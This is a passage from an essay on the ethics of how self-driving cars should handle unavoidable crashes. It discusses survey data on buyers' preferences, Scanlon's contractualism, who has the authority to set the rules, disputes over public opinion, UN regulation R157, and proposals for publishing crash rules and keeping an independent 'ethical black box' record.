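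Survey participants were less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people than to have others own one. When asked to imagine riding with a family member, 259 people rated their likelihood of buying a car that would minimise casualties at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that would protect its passengers. Another 267 people divided 100 points among several kinds of software. They gave software that would kill its own passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

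Respondents also tended not to support a law requiring the sacrifice, rating it below the midpoint of the scale on average even when it would save ten lives. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues infer that requiring cars to minimise casualties could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

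Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, automated cars would prevent 900 of them, and a self-sacrifice rule would prevent another five. If buyers' refusal to accept the rule delayed the cars by one year, the delay would lose as many lives as the rule would save in 180 years. A regulator could reasonably give this argument to the family of a pedestrian killed by a passenger-protecting car. A car buyer would find it harder to give, because the argument works only if buyers like her refuse to accept a rule that many of them consider right.

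Bonnefon and colleagues warn that their figures reflect opinion at the start of a public debate and may not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also advises against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues put people in a virtual car and included a condition involving self-sacrifice. Participants generally spared the greater number, but nobody dies in a simulator, so the result is weak evidence of what people would pay for. Buyers' preferences may also matter less if people mostly hail automated cars, although a taxi company competing for passengers would still be tempted to protect them first.

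### When every rule costs a life

Without everyone's consent, designers have to fall back on Scanlon's question of whether anyone could reasonably reject the rule. The fact that a rule leads to someone's death does not seem to be enough to make it reasonable for that person to reject it. Suppose a car will kill either its only passenger or a pedestrian, neither of whom is to blame. If each could reject any rule that led to their own death, every rule would fail and the car would act wrongly whatever it did.

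Whether an objection is reasonable depends on the alternatives. A pedestrian can reject a rule that always saves the passenger, because drawing lots would give her an even chance without giving anyone else less than that. Neither the pedestrian nor the passenger can reject the lottery for the same reason, since any other odds would leave one of them with less than an even chance. A designer who prefers the car to stay on course needs a further reason that both could accept, such as making cars predictable.

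Once the pedestrian knows she has lost the draw, she might ask for the result to be set aside, but the passenger could object to dying just as strongly. So she cannot reasonably reject the rule. Scanlon's test does not require her to welcome the result, though, and she may still do all she can to jump out of the way.

A pedestrian who loses under a fair rule still has a complaint. Her claim was a reason to spare her, and it does not disappear because the passenger won the draw. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who breaks into a stranger's cabin to survive a blizzard and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong, but he owes the owner compensation. The pedestrian has lost far more than the cabin's owner, and she or her family can expect compensation and an explanation from those who put the car on the road.

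She may also have grounds to object to how the car drove, even if the rule was fair. The car may have been going too fast beforehand, or it may have broken the traffic code. In their 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues describe the code as the way road users settle conflicting claims in normal conditions. They warn that if a car abandons the code in an emergency, whoever is worse off as a result may challenge the decision as unfair, perhaps in court. This is a good point about someone who relied on the code, such as a driver who stayed in her own lane, but it is weaker when the car crosses an empty lane and hurts nobody.

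### Whether anyone can give the reasons

One could object that justification is the wrong standard here, because a machine cannot justify anything to anybody. Evans and colleagues accept the premise, arguing that a computer processes symbols without understanding what they refer to. A program trained on pictures labelled "cat" knows nothing about real cats, and it doesn't understand dignity, fairness or why its programmers made their choices. They conclude that machines cannot make ethical decisions and that people must limit what machines do.

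The objection therefore fails, because in the division of labour that Evans and colleagues describe, people choose the principle and the car only carries it out. If designers choose a principle that exposes others to death, they owe reasons to the person harmed. They never considered her particular crash, but legislators do not consider particular defendants either, and we still expect them to justify the law. A human driver with half a second to react, by contrast, may have no reasons to give except those she thinks of afterwards.

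Harm is harder to justify if nobody chose the principle behind it. The 2023 chapter proposes letting machine learning set many of the software's parameters from driving data. Designers would first fit the ethical weights to selected dilemmas, then fit the other parameters to be consistent with those weights. A bereaved family could at least ask why the designers selected those dilemmas and what results they wanted. If a manufacturer instead trained a neural network on ordinary driving and it happened to favour passengers, nobody could give a reason for the preference. The manufacturer would have to explain why it sold the car without checking for such a preference.

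### Who has the authority to decide

Even a manufacturer with good reasons might be asked what entitled a company to decide. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez answer that the decision is political rather than moral. A driver whose brakes fail asks what she should do, given other people's interests, while a lawmaker regulating thousands of cars asks what "we" should do, given the community's ends and the means available. The three authors argue that moral theory cannot settle the lawmaker's question because philosophers disagree about crashes much as the public does, and somebody still has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

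They think lawmakers should take moral opinions into account as social facts, without simply enacting them. A parliament that wanted to save as many lives as possible could give pedestrians priority because they are the weaker side, while a community that ranked freedom above safety might choose differently. They oppose letting buyers choose how altruistic their software is, and would rather consult the public through consensus conferences, where citizens deliberate with experts. They want these citizens to consider the community's values and the public good rather than their own particular values.

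This is a good account of who may decide, but it gives the pedestrian no reason why she should be the one to die. A majority could pursue its ends by putting most of the danger on the few who never ride in cars. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues say that priority for pedestrians favours no part of society, because all of us can walk one day and travel by car the next. Like Gogoll and Müller's argument, this fails for people who never ride. Children and foreign visitors also cannot vote on the rule. People who lose a fair vote have a reason to respect the law, but they can still object that it treats them unfairly, and Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues accept that anyone may judge a political decision morally.

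In their 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair try to combine public opinion with moral theory. According to Hölzer's review, they think moral theory should guide people in practice, so its conclusions must be accessible to them. Because majorities can be prejudiced, they use the method of Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, which filters out biased preferences before combining the two, and they add human rights to break ties. In their example, surveys give no clear answer about whether to spare the young, and neither do moral theories, since Kantians reject distinctions by age and utilitarians tend to favour the young. They then use the human right to equality to break the tie in favour of ignoring age.

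Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, is sympathetic to Paulo and Kirchmair but finds several gaps. They do not say how much weight to give public opinion when it conflicts with theory. Human rights may rule out some policies without determining which of the rest to adopt, and on age they only support a conclusion that Kantians had already reached.

Paulo and Kirchmair present the public's wish to save the larger group as perhaps their most important finding. They write that when Bigman and Gray's participants could choose equal treatment, 81.6 per cent still chose to save more lives and only 17.9 per cent chose equality. Hölzer's most damaging criticism is that the supplementary material for Bigman and Gray's study appears to give these figures the other way round. If he is right, the survey counts against the claim that the public has endorsed harm minimisation,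 though it remains unclear what participants thought "equal treatment" of one person and several would involve.

Hölzer also objects that the book relies on cases with known outcomes, whereas real cars must act on probabilities and cannot always tell how many people are present. He would make braking the default. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, R157, already comes close to this. It allows a car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users, causes no collision with anyone in its predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard. A public rule like this gives a harmed person a definite standard to hold the manufacturer to.

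### What to publish and record

Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the surveys of car buyers, argues in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) that an "algorithmic social contract" is missing. He says society must agree who gains and who loses when software makes decisions with wide effects, and must then be able to check that the software follows the agreement. His example is a car that protects its paying passengers first, which raises the risk to pedestrians. He also says that ethicists often cannot state their expectations in a form engineers can use, and that engineers cannot always describe a system's behaviour in a form ethicists can judge.

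A developer could close much of this gap by publishing the following before the cars go on sale:

- the rule in ordinary language, including which manoeuvres it forbids and any priority for passengers
- the injury estimates, weights and cut-offs that the software uses
- the car's choices in a set of standard cases, including very close ones
- the predicted risk to passengers, cyclists and people who only walk, shown separately
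- the main alternatives that the designers rejected, and the strongest objection to each, including the one they chose

Simple rules make a car's decisions easier to justify to the people harmed. Hübner and White point out that a car with fixed limits, such as never entering certain areas, is easier to understand after a crash, and easier for other drivers to anticipate, than one that optimises freely. A developer whose software contains no explicit rule can still publish the test results and the risk to each group. Publication may also help people to exploit the cars, for instance by stepping in front of them. This risk could justify giving a few details only to a regulator, but it is a poor reason to hide whose safety comes first.

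After a crash, the injured person needs evidence about her own case. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, similar in purpose to an aircraft's flight recorder. Its contents should depend on what she might want to dispute.

| Her complaint | What she needs to see |
|---|---|
| The car got the facts wrong | Sensor data, the people it detected and how certain it was |
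| The emergency was avoidable | Speed, warnings and planned path in the period before the crash |
| The car did not follow its own rule | Software version, owner's settings, every option considered, the predicted harm to each person and the reason for excluding any option |
| The rule was unfair | The published rule, the rejected alternatives and the designers' reasons |

The street case shows why the individual predictions matter. When the software minimised the largest expected harm at the higher speed, it hit the pedestrian only because her expected harm was very slightly lower than the passengers'. If the record showed only that the collision was unavoidable, she would have nothing to dispute. With both figures, her lawyer could show how close the decision was and ask an expert whether the estimate of her injuries was too low.

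The manufacturer should not be the only one to hold the record, because the pedestrian is accusing it. An independent investigator could keep a copy, remove private information about other people and rerun the software with corrected facts. Gros and colleagues propose a system of linked reviews in which experience on the road informs design and legal oversight, and successful complaints could inform them too. If the pedestrian proves that the injury estimate was wrong, every car with that software has the same fault, so the manufacturer should correct them all and reopen earlier crashes in which the car's decision depended on the same estimate.
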